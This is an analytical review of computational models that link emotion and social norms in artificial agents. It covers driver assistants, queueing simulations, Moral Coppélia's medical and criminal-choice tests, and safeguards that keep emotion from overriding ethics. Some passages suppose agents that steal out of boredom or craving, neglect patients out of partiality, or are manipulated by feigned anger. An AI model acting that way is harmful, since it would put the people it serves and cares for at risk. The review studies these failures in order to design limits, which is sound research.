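The rain, the fine and the risk of an accident are the same in every row. Only the top 6% of the permitted range leads to compliance, and nothing in psychology or traffic law gives a reason to choose a weight of 0.95 over one of 0.9.

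Criado and colleagues might reply that the model should work this way. They want the assistant to decide as its user would, so that people can trust it with tasks that norms regulate, and users differ in how much they care about shame. But fidelity to one particular person makes the safety of everyone else on the road depend on a personality setting. A designer could avoid this by making the heavy-rain norm a hard constraint, but Criado and colleagues reject hard constraints for the assistant because sometimes no route satisfies every norm and because the user may want to break some norms.

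### A fear that takes no account of risk

The fear formula has a stranger problem because it divides by the total probability. If the agent predicts only one consequence, the probability cancels out and fear equals −d. A 1% risk of an accident then produces the same fear as a 25% risk, the maximum of 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.25. Criado and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this, since they describe probability as one of the main factors in the intensity of fear.

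The problem doesn't change the verdict in their example, because shame is already 1 and the combined emotion can't go any higher, but it can change the verdict for less important norms. Suppose the salience of the heavy-rain norm is 0.5 and the risk of an accident is 1%. The formula still gives a fear of 1, which raises the combined emotion to 1, and the assistant obeys with the same willingness of 0.12. Without the division, the combined emotion would be 0.505 and willingness −0.05, so the assistant would ignore the norm. As long as an accident is the only consequence the assistant predicts, neither the size of the risk nor the importance of the norm makes any difference.

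Fear also changes sharply when the agent considers another consequence. Suppose the risk is 25% and the assistant notices that speeding will certainly get the driver home earlier, which has a desirability of 0.5. Fear is now −(−0.25 + 0.5) / 1.25 = −0.2, so one modest benefit has changed the greatest possible fear to mild hope. Without the division, fear would have changed from 0.25 to −0.25.

Here the risk rises from one in a hundred to one in four, which is morally relevant, but the agent's fear can't change. Dropping the division would fix this, though a designer would then have to cap the total, because a long list of bad consequences could push fear above 1.

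### Seven types of agent

Setting each of the three weights to 0 or 1 gives seven types of agent, excluding the one with all three at 0, which has no reasons. Criado and colleagues compared them over 1,000 runs of the traffic scenario. For each run, they drew new values for the norm's salience, the driver's desires and the risk of an accident, and placed the rain in one of ten areas. The table's second column gives the formula's result for the heavy-rain example above, and the third describes the results of the 1,000 runs.

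| Type (factors with a weight of 1) | Heavy-rain example | 1,000 varied runs |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist (interest) | −0.90, violates | never obeyed, usually violated |
| Cautious (sanctions) | 0.25, obeys | usually obeyed, never violated |
| Emotional (emotion) | 1.00, obeys | almost always obeyed, never violated |
| Egoist–cautious | −0.33, violates | mixed |
| Egoist–emotional | 0.05, ignores | mixed |
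| Cautious–emotional | 0.63, obeys | almost always obeyed, the most compliant type |
| All three | 0.12, obeys | mixed |

The egoist agent ignored the norm only where there was no crowd to impress, and the cautious agent only where fines were low. The emotional agent ignored it when the norm was not very salient and light traffic made an accident unlikely.

The middle column also shows that a second reason to obey can lower an agent's willingness, because the formula averages reasons instead of adding them. The emotional agent's willingness is 1.00, but an agent that also wants to avoid a small fine has a willingness of only 0.63.

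A separate test, also of 1,000 runs, used random norms and desires instead of a traffic scenario. Each run had up to 10 norms, which could apply in up to 100 ways, along with 10 goals and up to 100 causal beliefs. Egoists ignored the most norms. Egoists and cautious agents obeyed norms about as often as they violated them, since a random norm is as likely to help a goal as to hinder it. Emotional agents obeyed the most, and they followed nearly all norms when every norm had a salience above 0.5. They also obeyed more when they knew only 10 causal relationships, because an agent that can't foresee any consequences has nothing to weigh against shame. Criado and colleagues advise against purely emotional agents in both situations.

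The formulas make most of these results inevitable. Shame can't fall below zero, so it can only favour obedience, and an agent that counts it will obey more often than one that doesn't. The runs confirm that the program works as its designers intended. They don't show whether the agents behave like people, because Criado and colleagues left that comparison for later. Because shame depends on how important society considers a norm, an agent in a society that valued a cruel norm highly would be ashamed to break it.

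### Four links between norms and emotions

Anticipated shame is only one way to connect an emotion with a norm. Argente and colleagues distinguish four.

- Emotions affect the decision whether to obey. Staller and Petta's hungry agents work this way, and so does the willingness model.
- Obeying or breaking a norm produces emotions. In a design by Ferreira and colleagues, a virtual character lights a cigarette in a bar where smoking is forbidden. The smoker's own reaction is shame and the others' is reproach, with an intensity that depends on how blameworthy and how unexpected the act is and on how the characters are related. The emotions resembled those of people in similar situations.
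- Emotions enforce norms. In a model by von Scheve and colleagues, an observer's contempt or disgust is itself the penalty and causes shame in the offender. Similar situations later bring the negative emotion back.
- Emotions help to turn a social norm into a principle of the agent's own, which it follows even when nobody is watching.

Argente and colleagues sketched an architecture that would let agents form such principles. Each norm has an "expected mood", which records how obeying or breaking the norm is likely to affect the agent or its group, and a list of the emotions that either choice will trigger. As these emotions recur, the agent updates its lasting concerns.

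The process doesn't guarantee a good principle. In their example, a taxi driver whom colleagues reject for jumping the queue may adopt the principle of complying with norms. But another driver who jumps the queue may enjoy the extra money more than the rejection hurts, and adopt the principle of putting profit before colleagues.

### Moods and masks in Jason

Some of the same researchers later turned the sketch into a design for Jason, a platform for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) describes a norm with six parts: its type (obligation or prohibition), the plan it concerns, a time limit, its relevance, the roles whose holders will react emotionally, and the expected effect of compliance on the agent's pleasure and arousal. Each agent also has a level of rebelliousness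 from 0 to 1.

When an agent learns a norm, it writes two versions of the plan, one that complies and one that doesn't. It then scores both and carries out the one with the higher score:

comply = (1 − R) · A · (m − m′) + V

break = R · (100 − A) · (m + m′) − V

R is rebelliousness, A the percentage of agents that the norm affects, m the agent's current mood, m′ its new mood, and V the norm's relevance.

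In a demonstration, a university orders its teachers to wear face masks in class. One professor is a conformist and the other a rebel. Pérez and colleagues describe how the rebel at first refuses, meets with disapproval from the students, and complies once the norm's relevance rises enough. They report no measurements, and the printed formulas don't produce this outcome. The norm affects everyone, so A is 100 and the break score reduces to −V. The mask norm has a relevance of 50, so breaking it scores −50 for any agent, however rebellious. Complying changes mood by only 0.5, which isn't enough to bring the comply score below zero. Both professors should therefore wear masks from the first lesson.

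Citing research on people, Pérez and colleagues intend a better mood to make an agent less likely to comply, so a euphoric driver may go through a red light. This fits the experiments in which happy people paid less attention to norms. But the driver's euphoria may come from good news at home, in which case it would distort the decision to go through the light. The willingness model avoids this distortion because it doesn't include mood.

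A worse mood does not always make an agent more compliant. In MicroPsi, an emotion model that Argente and colleagues describe, anger follows a failure to reach a goal. It makes the agent act urgently and impulsively and examine its surroundings more narrowly. An angry agent choosing its next goal could easily prioritize the frustrated one and disregard a norm that conflicted with it. Shame and anger are both unpleasant, but shame is a reason to comply and anger can be a reason not to. A single mood variable would also lose this difference, so an angry agent might become more obedient.

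The Jason agents can also learn unstated norms. In the demonstration, the students dislike masks outdoors, and whenever they see the conformist agent wearing one on campus, they send it a reaction such as −0.1 for pleasure and −0.2 for arousal. The agent adds up these values. Once both totals fall below −0.5, which takes six such messages, it rewrites its plan and takes the mask off outside. It learns what the students like without checking whether they have a good reason.

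### Disapproval in a queue

Emotions expressed by other agents can give an agent a reason to comply with a norm. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated 400 agents that had to queue for food at a shop that served eight at a time. Each agent's health started at up to 100 and fell by one point per step, and the agent died if it reached zero. Agents in the queue could wait or push in. In the Noe society, agents that saw someone push in expressed a negative emotion towards the offender, and they expressed a positive one towards those who waited. These expressions amplified the outcomes that an agent considered when it chose its next action, and each one faded within two steps.

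Tzeng and colleagues used three other societies for comparison. Obedient agents always queued. Anarchic agents pushed in whenever they couldn't get food. Sanctioning agents rewarded and penalised one another directly, without emotions, and learned from experience. They ran each society ten times for 3,000 steps and averaged the results.

| Society | Norm followed | Deaths | Average health | Average wait |
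|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents established the norm after about 100 steps, while the sanctioning society took 1,500. During that time, some sanctioning agents exploited those that had already learned to queue, and many of the compliant agents died waiting. Over 40% of that society was dead by the end. The survivors had short waits and good health, partly because so few were left to compete with them, so the columns for waiting time and health are misleading without the death count.

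Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions and emotions together enforce norms better than sanctions alone. Their design can't show this, because Noe agents respond to emotions and estimate the outcomes of obeying and disobeying, while sanctioning agents do neither. Tzeng and colleagues themselves attribute the deaths in the sanctioning society to its agents' failure to consider severe consequences. A fifth society that estimated outcomes but had no emotions would have separated the two explanations.

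Emotions gave almost the same results as the obedient society's built-in rule to queue, with only about one fewer death. They would be more useful where nobody could write the rule in advance, but the simulation had only one norm, which its designers chose. The 99% figure also doesn't show whether the few agents that pushed in were close to starving, when pushing in would be easiest to excuse.

### When a bad mood means "consume less"

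In Noe, the programmers decided that disapproval would discourage pushing in. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) asks how such a connection could arise without anyone programming it. The paper mentions the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who struggled to get the words out when he tried to ask a stranger on the subway for a seat, although he faced no penalty for asking.

Their simulation begins with 100 agents that share a renewable food supply. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit their traits with occasional mutations. Each agent has a mood, a single number that changes at every step:

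new mood = (old mood + α · (s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + …)) · β

amount eaten = basic bite + mood · w

The *s* terms are signals such as hunger, recent energy gain, injury from punishment and the sight of others being punished. Alpha sets how strongly these signals affect mood, and beta sets how much mood persists. All these settings and weights start random, including whether hunger raises or lowers mood and whether a higher mood makes the agent eat more or less. Evolution then adjusts them over 2,000 steps.

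Anagnou and colleagues ran two conditions 1,000 times each. Under competition, agents affected one another only by eating from the same supply. Under punishment, each agent could also look at what the previous ten had eaten and penalise any that exceeded its own limit. A punishment took 0.6 units of energy from the offender and 0.06 from the punisher.

Under competition, agents evolved to eat more in a bad mood. An agent that was losing energy took more food, and populations grew while food was plentiful, then collapsed. Under punishment, agents evolved to eat less in a bad mood, even when short of energy, because losing energy often meant that others had punished them for eating too much. Agents also tended to eat less when they saw others punished.

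These patterns come from correlations between evolved weights, so Anagnou and colleagues tested them by intervening. Every 500 steps, they raised the mood of all agents in the punishment condition for 200 steps. On average the agents ate more, as expected, and also punished more, though some populations reacted differently. The benefit of punishment to the group is less certain. Only some of the punishment runs avoided the cycle of growth and collapse, and their populations stayed very small because punishment used so much energy.

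The simulation shows that a mood has no fixed moral content. A bad mood, meaning one that goes with losing energy, led to greed in one setting and restraint in the other. Anagnou and colleagues could label moods good or bad only after checking which direction of mood went with gaining energy, because reversing the sign of every weight leading into and out of mood would not change the agent's behavior. A designer who copies a bad mood from people therefore copies nothing moral until the agent also has links from events to mood and from mood to action.

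Under punishment, populations settled on very different levels of consumption, some low and some high, whereas under competition they all converged on the maximum. The restraint under punishment was therefore not especially moral either, since a mood that evolves under punishment supports whatever limit the group happens to enforce. Anagnou and colleagues conclude that there is no "right way" to feel, because the reaction that best helps an agent survive and reproduce depends on the setting. Their result leaves open whether some reactions are morally better than others.

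Once agents react to bad moods in the same way, one agent could restrain another by making it feel bad, without having to punish it. Anagnou and colleagues haven't simulated this yet, but they warn that some agents might evolve to ignore the signal and others might abuse it to keep rivals away from the food. Neither problem arises in Noe, because its agents always express what they feel and always read one another correctly. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that people can also use emotions to persuade or deceive. An assistant that treated every display of anger as evidence of a broken norm would be easy to manipulate, since anyone could make it change course by acting offended.

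## Can adding emotion to moral rules reproduce human verdicts?

Criado and colleagues never compared their driver's assistant with real drivers. Researchers at VU University Amsterdam tested Moral Coppélia, their program for moral decisions, against medical ethicists, then against the usual answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, and later against people's own estimates of how likely they were to break the law. Weights that reproduce one of these sets of responses may not reproduce another.

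### Six patients who refuse treatment

The first version, described in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012), had no emotions. It used three principles from medical ethics with fixed weights: autonomy (respect the patient's decision) at 1, non-maleficence (avoid harm) at 0.74 and beneficence (do good) at 0.52. The order of the weights follows a widely shared view in medical ethics that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the patient isn't deciding fully autonomously, and only to prevent harm or the loss of a large benefit. Later descriptions add justice as a fourth principle with the lowest priority, but this version didn't include it.

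For each action, the program takes a number from −1 to 1 for how far the action serves each principle, and adds them up:

morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

The test cases come from *Deciding for Others* (1989) by the ethicists Buchanan and Brock. In the first, a patient with an irrational fear of medicines refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him goes somewhat against his autonomy (−0.5) but fully serves the other two principles (+1 each), so it scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.76. The table gives the formula's results for all six cases. A few of Pontier and Hoorn's reported scores differ from these by up to 0.04, which doesn't affect any verdict.

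| Treatment refused, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.76 | try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 0.76 | 1.74 | accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 0.13 | 2.37 | accept |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 | accept |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months, denial of the cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 | try again |
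| Simple surgery on a facial growth, depression | 0.02 | −0.02 | try again |

The program's verdicts match the ethicists' in every case, but only with an extra rule that gives a bonus of 2 to any action that fully serves autonomy. Without the bonus, accepting the religious patient's refusal of the life-saving antibiotic would score −0.26, and the program would try to change his mind.

No choice of weights would let a plain weighted sum reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. If A is the weight of autonomy and S is the sum of the other two weights, trying again wins in the chemotherapy case only if S is greater than A. In the religious case, accepting wins without a bonus only if S is less than 0.75A. These conditions can't both be true. Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge a similar earlier objection, that linear weights can't express how moral duties relate to one another.

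The bonus works as a hard constraint. Respecting a fully autonomous decision scores at least 1.74, and an action that does nothing for autonomy can't score more than 1.26. But the protection ends too abruptly. If the program rated the religious patient's autonomy at 0.99 instead of 1, accepting his refusal would score −0.27 and the program would press him to take the antibiotic. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether pressure from a religious leader makes his decision less than fully autonomous.

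Six correct answers are also modest evidence. Pontier and Hoorn took the verdicts and the ratings of each action from the same book, so the ethicists had already decided how autonomous each patient was, and that rating is the only difference between the first two cases. The program was never tested on a case that its designers hadn't seen. As Pontier and Hoorn point out, most laypeople might well press a patient to take a life-saving drug, in which case the version without the bonus would be closer to public opinion.

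A later version, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues' *Moral Coppélia*, breaks autonomy down further, into the product of negative and positive autonomy. Negative autonomy, or freedom from interference, is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. Positive autonomy, the ability to make a meaningful choice, is the product of information, cognitive functioning and reflection, so a patient who lacks any one of these has no positive autonomy. The program could favour restricting an addict's freedom during rehabilitation, because this might improve the addict's capacity to choose later. Pontier and colleagues report that its output matched verdicts of Dutch health judges, who sometimes allowed coercion for this reason.

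However, because the scores are multiplied, someone who scores 0.9 on each of information, functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of only 0.73. If a designer also kept the bonus for full autonomy, hardly any real patient would qualify for it.

### One score for two dilemmas

The morality score depends only on the number of deaths, which is the same in the footbridge and trolley dilemmas, so the program must give both sacrifices the same verdict. Pontier and colleagues infer that no reasoner built on principles alone can simulate human moral decisions. They rely on Greene and colleagues' view that no consistent, readily accessible set of principles captures people's answers to such cases.

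This goes too far. The program fails because none of its principles concerns how the victim dies. A norm against using physical force on a bystander, ranked above saving more lives, would give both of the usual answers without any emotion. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on trolley-type dilemmas, already represents morality as ordered sequences of norms, which it calls morality chains. Moral Coppélia doesn't work out its reaction to a new variant, because somebody has to supply its beliefs about how each act will feel. This weakens a possible defense of it, that one emotional reaction might cover all new variants, whereas designers would have to add a norm for each.

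Pontier and colleagues attribute the reaction to distance, since the stranger stands beside the person deciding and the people on the track are far away. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment that gives this some support. People were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when the scenario implied greater distance, and guilt, shame and regret were strongest when the victim was close. Participants also associated stronger emotions with the option they rejected than with the one they chose. They may have picked the option that would upset them less, or they may have chosen for some other reason and then found the rejected option more upsetting. The footbridge case differs from the switch case in more than distance, since pushing takes physical force and uses the victim's body to stop the trolley.

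### Adding the expected emotion

Moral Coppélia takes its emotional part from Silicon Coppélia, an older program that simulates how people become involved with, or keep their distance from, a robot or another person. Hoorn, Baier and colleagues later set out a full formal version in *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, in which the agent appraises its user in several domains, including ethics.

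The combined agent predicts how each action would make it feel. For each emotion, it mixes the action's believed effect with its current level of that emotion:

expected emotion = (1 − p) × believed effect + p × current emotion

Here *p* is persistence, the share of the current emotion that lasts. The agent also has a desired level for every emotion. It measures the gap between the desired and expected levels, whichever is higher, and subtracts the weighted gaps from 1. The result is the action's expected emotional state, which is 1 if the agent would feel exactly as it wants to. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected satisfaction:

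satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × own utility + w₃ × emotional state

Own utility works like the morality score but uses the agent's own goals. The morality score therefore represents what is good for everyone, while own utility represents what is good for the agent.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can separate the two dilemmas. Suppose guilt is the only emotion, the agent wants no guilt, and persistence is zero. The agent has no personal stake, so its own utility drops out of the calculation. Morality and emotion each have a weight of 0.5.

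| Action | Morality | Expected guilt | Emotional state | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Push the stranger | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Do nothing, in either case | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The agent throws the switch and refuses to push the stranger, as most people do. If the two weights always add up to 1, any emotion weight between 0.4 and 0.8 reproduces these answers. Below 0.4 the agent pushes the stranger, and above 0.8 it won't throw the switch. Because the range is so wide, we can't infer much from two verdicts about which weight people use, if they use one at all.

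The guilt values are just as flexible. If the two acts swapped values, the agent would push the stranger and leave the switch alone, the reverse of what people do. Because the formula can produce either pattern, its match with the human one is not evidence that people decide this way. To get evidence, researchers would need to take the guilt values from a source other than the verdicts, such as asking people how guilty they would feel, and then correctly predict verdicts on dilemmas they had not used to choose the weights.

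### When a current mood matters

Because the expected emotion includes the current one, an emotion from an unrelated event could distort the choice. Whether it does depends on the desired level. An agent that wants no guilt expects the same extra amount from every option if it already feels guilty, so its guilt about something else cancels out. (Persistence still weakens the influence of emotion, because each action then changes the expected level by less.)

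An emotion that the agent wants in moderation doesn't cancel out. Pontier and colleagues give the example of a belief that shoplifting leads to an excitement of 0.6. Suppose leaving the shop empty-handed leads to 0.1, the desired level is 0.5 and persistence is 0.5. A bored agent, with a current excitement of 0, expects 0.3 from stealing and 0.05 from leaving empty-handed, so stealing brings it closer to the level it wants. If the agent has just come from a thrilling football match, with an excitement of 1, it expects 0.8 and 0.55, so leaving empty-handed is better. With enough weight on emotion, boredom from an uneventful morning could decide whether the agent steals, even though the goods and their owner are the same in both cases.

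### Predicting who would break the law

The shoplifting example comes from a study of criminal decisions that draws on a theory by the criminologist Jean-Louis van Gelder. In this theory, people consider an offence in two ways. In a "cool" mode, they weigh the advantages, disadvantages and risk of getting caught, while in a "hot" mode they respond to feelings and mostly ignore probabilities. This could explain why severe punishments do little to reduce crime. *Rational misbehavior?* tested a version of the theory on undergraduates, using scenarios about illegal downloading and insurance fraud.

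For their own study, Pontier and colleagues used answers from 153 people. Each read four scenarios, estimated the probability of making the criminal choice, and rated how risky it seemed and how bad it would feel. Each also completed a personality measure of honesty and humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of interest in wealth and status. The researchers then set up one agent per participant:

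- Perceived risk determined the agent's own utility.
- Expected bad feelings determined its emotional state.
- The honesty and humility score determined the weight of morality.

Pontier and colleagues tuned the remaining parameters on half of the sample and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The full model predicted better than reduced models that used the moral, rational or emotional factor alone. They call the full model's prediction error "relatively low" but give no figures for it or for the reduced models, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was.

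The weights are also hard to reconstruct. According to the text, whatever weight morality leaves over goes to the rational and emotional factors. The formulas, however, add where they should presumably multiply:

weight of a factor = (1 − weight of morality) + share × optimal weight

Suppose morality has a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the other two factors. If each of those has a share of 0.5 and an optimal weight of 0.5, each gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The three weights then add up to 1.9, and morality has about 32% of the total instead of 60%. Multiplying instead of adding would keep the two factors' combined weight within the remaining 0.4. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but an agent rebuilt from these formulas would give morality much less weight than intended.

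Testing on separate people was a strength, because a model with more parameters nearly always fits the data used to tune it but can easily fail on new data. This one apparently didn't. The comparison was still easy to win, because almost any way of combining perceived risk, bad feelings and honesty should beat each one alone if each carries some information about who would offend. A simple regression on the same three measures might have predicted just as well, but the reported comparisons don't include one. The result therefore supports the view that all three factors matter, which criminologists already had reason to believe, more than it supports Moral Coppélia's account of how people combine them.

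The emotional ratings are also a problem because the same people supplied both the ratings and the estimates of what they would do. Someone who has already decided against insurance fraud may, because of that decision, report that it would feel bad. Nobody in the study committed a crime, so the agents predicted what people said they would do.

### A good model of an offender

Even perfect prediction would show only that the agent reproduces human verdicts. In this study, a participant's honesty determines how much weight morality gets. If someone has little honesty and expects to feel fine after a fraud, an accurate agent has to favour the fraud, so fitting that person more closely makes its advice worse.

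Beyond prediction, Pontier and colleagues suggest that a moral reasoner could become the "ethically 'better half' of a potential perpetrator", and that a likeable robot might keep people from offending. This is a reasonable use, but it needs two sets of weights. A program could use the fitted weights to estimate when its user is likely to give in to temptation, and a fixed set, independent of the user's honesty, to decide what to recommend. An agent that used the fitted weights for both would tend to recommend giving in when it predicted that the user would.

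Pontier and Hoorn make a similar distinction between applications. They want medical decision support to follow a strict ethical code, with the final answer always coming from moral reasoning. For a companion robot or a game character, they would give morality somewhat less weight and perhaps treat it like any other goal. They note that audiences often like naughty characters and may find morally perfect ones boring. They also argue that care is good only if it is personal, and that people react differently to the same machine. Staff on a post-natal ward loved the hospital robot TUG, whereas oncology staff found it rude and sometimes kicked it.

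The case for adding emotion to moral rules is convincing for stories and simulations of human choices, since a character who never gave in to fear or greed would be a poor imitation of a person. The case is harder to make for companion robots, because they care for real patients. Pontier and colleagues describe a carer who can either help one patient to the toilet or feed five others. Favouring the greater number, as in the standard trolley problem, means feeding the five, but they expect the opposite answer if the one patient is the carer's little girl. Many people would forgive a parent for this. A robot has no daughter, but Silicon Coppélia simulates involvement with the people it meets. If that involvement counted in its choices, the robot might reproduce this human partiality and neglect five residents for the one it talks to most.

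### LIDA and the stolen candy

Other researchers wanted emotion to be part of a complete model of the mind. In 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen explored how moral decisions could work in LIDA, a cognitive architecture (a general program for perception, memory and action). Pontier and Hoorn describe LIDA as combining sensory data with higher-level processes that interpret the situation and predict the results of actions. Wallach and colleagues argued that even an agent that follows duties or maximizes welfare may need emotional intelligence, a sense of self and an understanding of other minds. LIDA could in principle explain where an agent's emotional reactions come from, whereas Moral Coppélia relies on its inputs for them. But the moral part of LIDA wasn't fully implemented in 2012, so there were no verdicts to compare with people's.

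Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, proposed a simpler agent in 2013 that has no separate morality score. It has values such as honesty, each with a number for its importance to the agent and another for how widely society shares it. If something threatens a value, the agent adopts a goal of restoring it. It then compares its plans by the emotions it expects from them:

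plan utility = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

A plan produces joy when it achieves personal goals, distress when it ruins them, pride when it restores a value and self-reproach when it violates one. The agent adds up the importance of the goals or values concerned, multiplies the total by the plan's probability of success and divides by the plan's cost.

In Battaglino and colleagues' example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to Mary, and he can steal it or ask for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candy is worth 0.8 to him, stealing succeeds 90% of the time, asking succeeds 50% of the time, and both have a cost of 1. Asking then has a utility of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and stealing has a utility of 0.9 × (0.8 − honesty), where honesty is the sum of its two numbers. Max steals if that sum is below about 0.36. If the candy is worth 1.0 to him, the limit rises to about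 0.44, so a stronger craving can overcome a stronger sense of honesty. Battaglino and colleagues intend this, because they want believable characters for interactive stories and say they aren't building an ideal moral reasoner.

Self-reproach here is only the weight of the violated value, adjusted for probability and cost. A programmer could rename it "penalty for dishonesty" and Max would make the same choices. Like shame in Criado and colleagues' model, it is a prediction, so leftover moods can't change it. Emotions play a larger role after the act, when Max can show remorse or Mary can show anger. Battaglino and colleagues plan to add a general mood that influences the agent's thinking and behaviour, which would remove this protection against leftover moods.

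The formula gives odd results in moral dilemmas, where every plan violates a value. Suppose two plans each violate a value worth 1.2, bring no other emotion and are certain to succeed, but one takes 1 unit of work and the other takes 2. Self-reproach is 1.2 for the first plan and 0.6 for the second, so the agent does twice the work for an equally serious wrong. The formula also favors plans that will probably fail, even if the attempt alone would violate the value.

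The agent would also be poor at predicting its own feelings. When it chooses a plan, it divides the expected emotion by the cost, but after acting it multiplies by the cost. If a goal is worth 0.8, costs 2 and is certain to succeed, the agent expects a joy of 0.4 but then feels 1.6. People may well enjoy success more when they have worked for it, but then the agent should expect this when it chooses. Battaglino and colleagues left implementing the agent and checking its equations against human behaviour to future work.

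## How can designers keep emotion from overturning an agent's ethics?

In Moral Coppélia, boredom could determine whether an agent steals, and in Battaglino and colleagues' design, a strong enough craving overrides honesty. That may suit a fictional character, but a care robot needs limits on how much its emotion-like states can influence its actions. Designers can set these limits in at least six ways.

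The table applies each one to the robot that must either keep a patient's fall risk private or tell the family. Fear initially raises the weight of harm prevention by 60%, which is enough to make the robot tell the family. In one version, the fear comes from a smoke alarm that went off in another patient's home four hours ago, and in the other, it comes from this patient's stumble on the stairs an hour ago.

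| Safeguard | How it works here | After the smoke alarm | After the stumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fear changes the weight freely | tells | tells |
| Hard constraint | the robot may never reveal a confidence | silent | silent |
| Strict ranking | confidentiality comes first, and fear only breaks ties | silent | silent |
| Cap | fear may change a weight by at most 15% | silent | silent |
| Decay | fear halves every hour | silent | silent |
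| Filter | only fear about this patient counts | silent | tells |
| Display only | the robot sounds worried, but fear doesn't affect the scores | silent | silent |

All six prevent the distortion, but five also keep the robot's fear after the stumble from having any effect, even though the stumble is evidence of danger. This matters less if the robot also uses the stumble to revise its estimate of the risk, because the evidence then counts even without the fear.

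### Hard constraints and strict rankings

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built a system of hard constraints, called the ethical governor, for a simulated military drone (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*). It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition from the laws of war. Any other attack must still be required by the rules of engagement, and its expected damage must be proportionate. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside an authorized zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site, and it reported that reason.

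No emotion-like state enters this check, so none can override it directly. But the check relies on the drone's beliefs, so if a fear-like state made the drone mistake the cemetery for an open field, the prohibition wouldn't apply.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses hard constraints for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. It says they make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, an absolute rule of confidentiality would stop the care robot from telling the family even if the patient were unconscious.

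A strict ranking allows more flexibility. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define one in which each action gets a list of scores in order of priority, and the first score that differs decides between two actions. If the emotion-like state comes last, it can only break ties. In the moral equivalent, given in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), one requirement has priority over another if the agent must uphold the first no matter how often this means violating the second.

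The drawback is that a tiny difference on the top priority outweighs any difference on the lower ones. Suppose the robot ranks harm prevention above confidentiality. Telling the family will nearly always reduce the risk of a fall a little, so the robot would reveal the secret even for a reduction of one in a million. Exact ties are rare with such estimates, so confidentiality and emotion would almost never affect the decision. Some designers let a lower priority decide when the scores on the top one are close enough, but then a slight change in the robot's estimate, perhaps caused by fear, can again reverse the decision.

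Anthropic avoids a strict ranking for most of Claude's priorities. Higher ones should generally dominate, but lower ones still count towards an overall judgment.

### Choosing priorities in advance

Somebody has to choose and order the norms before the agent starts work. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) automated part of this choice in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*. A society ranks its values, and someone rates how far each candidate norm promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1. The program gives every value a utility, which is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values directly below it. A norm's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the utility of the value it refers to. A solver then finds the set of norms with the highest total score in which no two norms conflict or overlap, and it can also take costs into account.

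In Serramia and colleagues' example of an airport border, free movement ranks above safety. Suppose free movement has a utility of 0.9 and safety 0.5. A norm permitting everyone to cross freely scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while each duty to register a passport or fill in a form scores −0.4. The best set of norms should therefore contain only that permission, but they report two best sets, each of which also requires either locals or visitors to fill in a form. This result would make sense if the program ignored the values that a norm demotes.

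If designers choose a set of norms beforehand, an agent's fear during a shift can't change it. But chance can affect which norms are chosen, because the program orders equally ranked values at random. A second run could therefore give the same society different norms. The ranking also isn't strict, since two norms that each serve only safety would together score 1.0 and beat one norm that serves only free movement. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, as the median run with 5,000 norms took under four minutes.

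*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) presents a planning method in which the ranking of objectives depends on the context. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a mobile robot. A care robot using this method could put confidentiality first on ordinary visits and harm prevention first in emergencies. The researchers acknowledge that experts' subjective views often determine the order and that the choice has serious ethical implications. Emotion could still change the ranking if a fear-like state made the robot treat an ordinary visit as an emergency.

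### How far a weight can safely move

A cap keeps the weighted sum but limits how far emotion can move each weight. Suppose action A beats action B at the normal weights, and let dᵢ be A's satisfaction of norm *i* minus B's. A's lead is then:

lead = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Now suppose emotion can raise or lower each weight by at most a fraction *e*. In the worst case, it lowers every weight that favours A by the full fraction and raises every weight that favours B by the same fraction. Each norm then reduces the lead by *e* times its weight times the absolute difference in satisfaction. A therefore stays ahead whenever:

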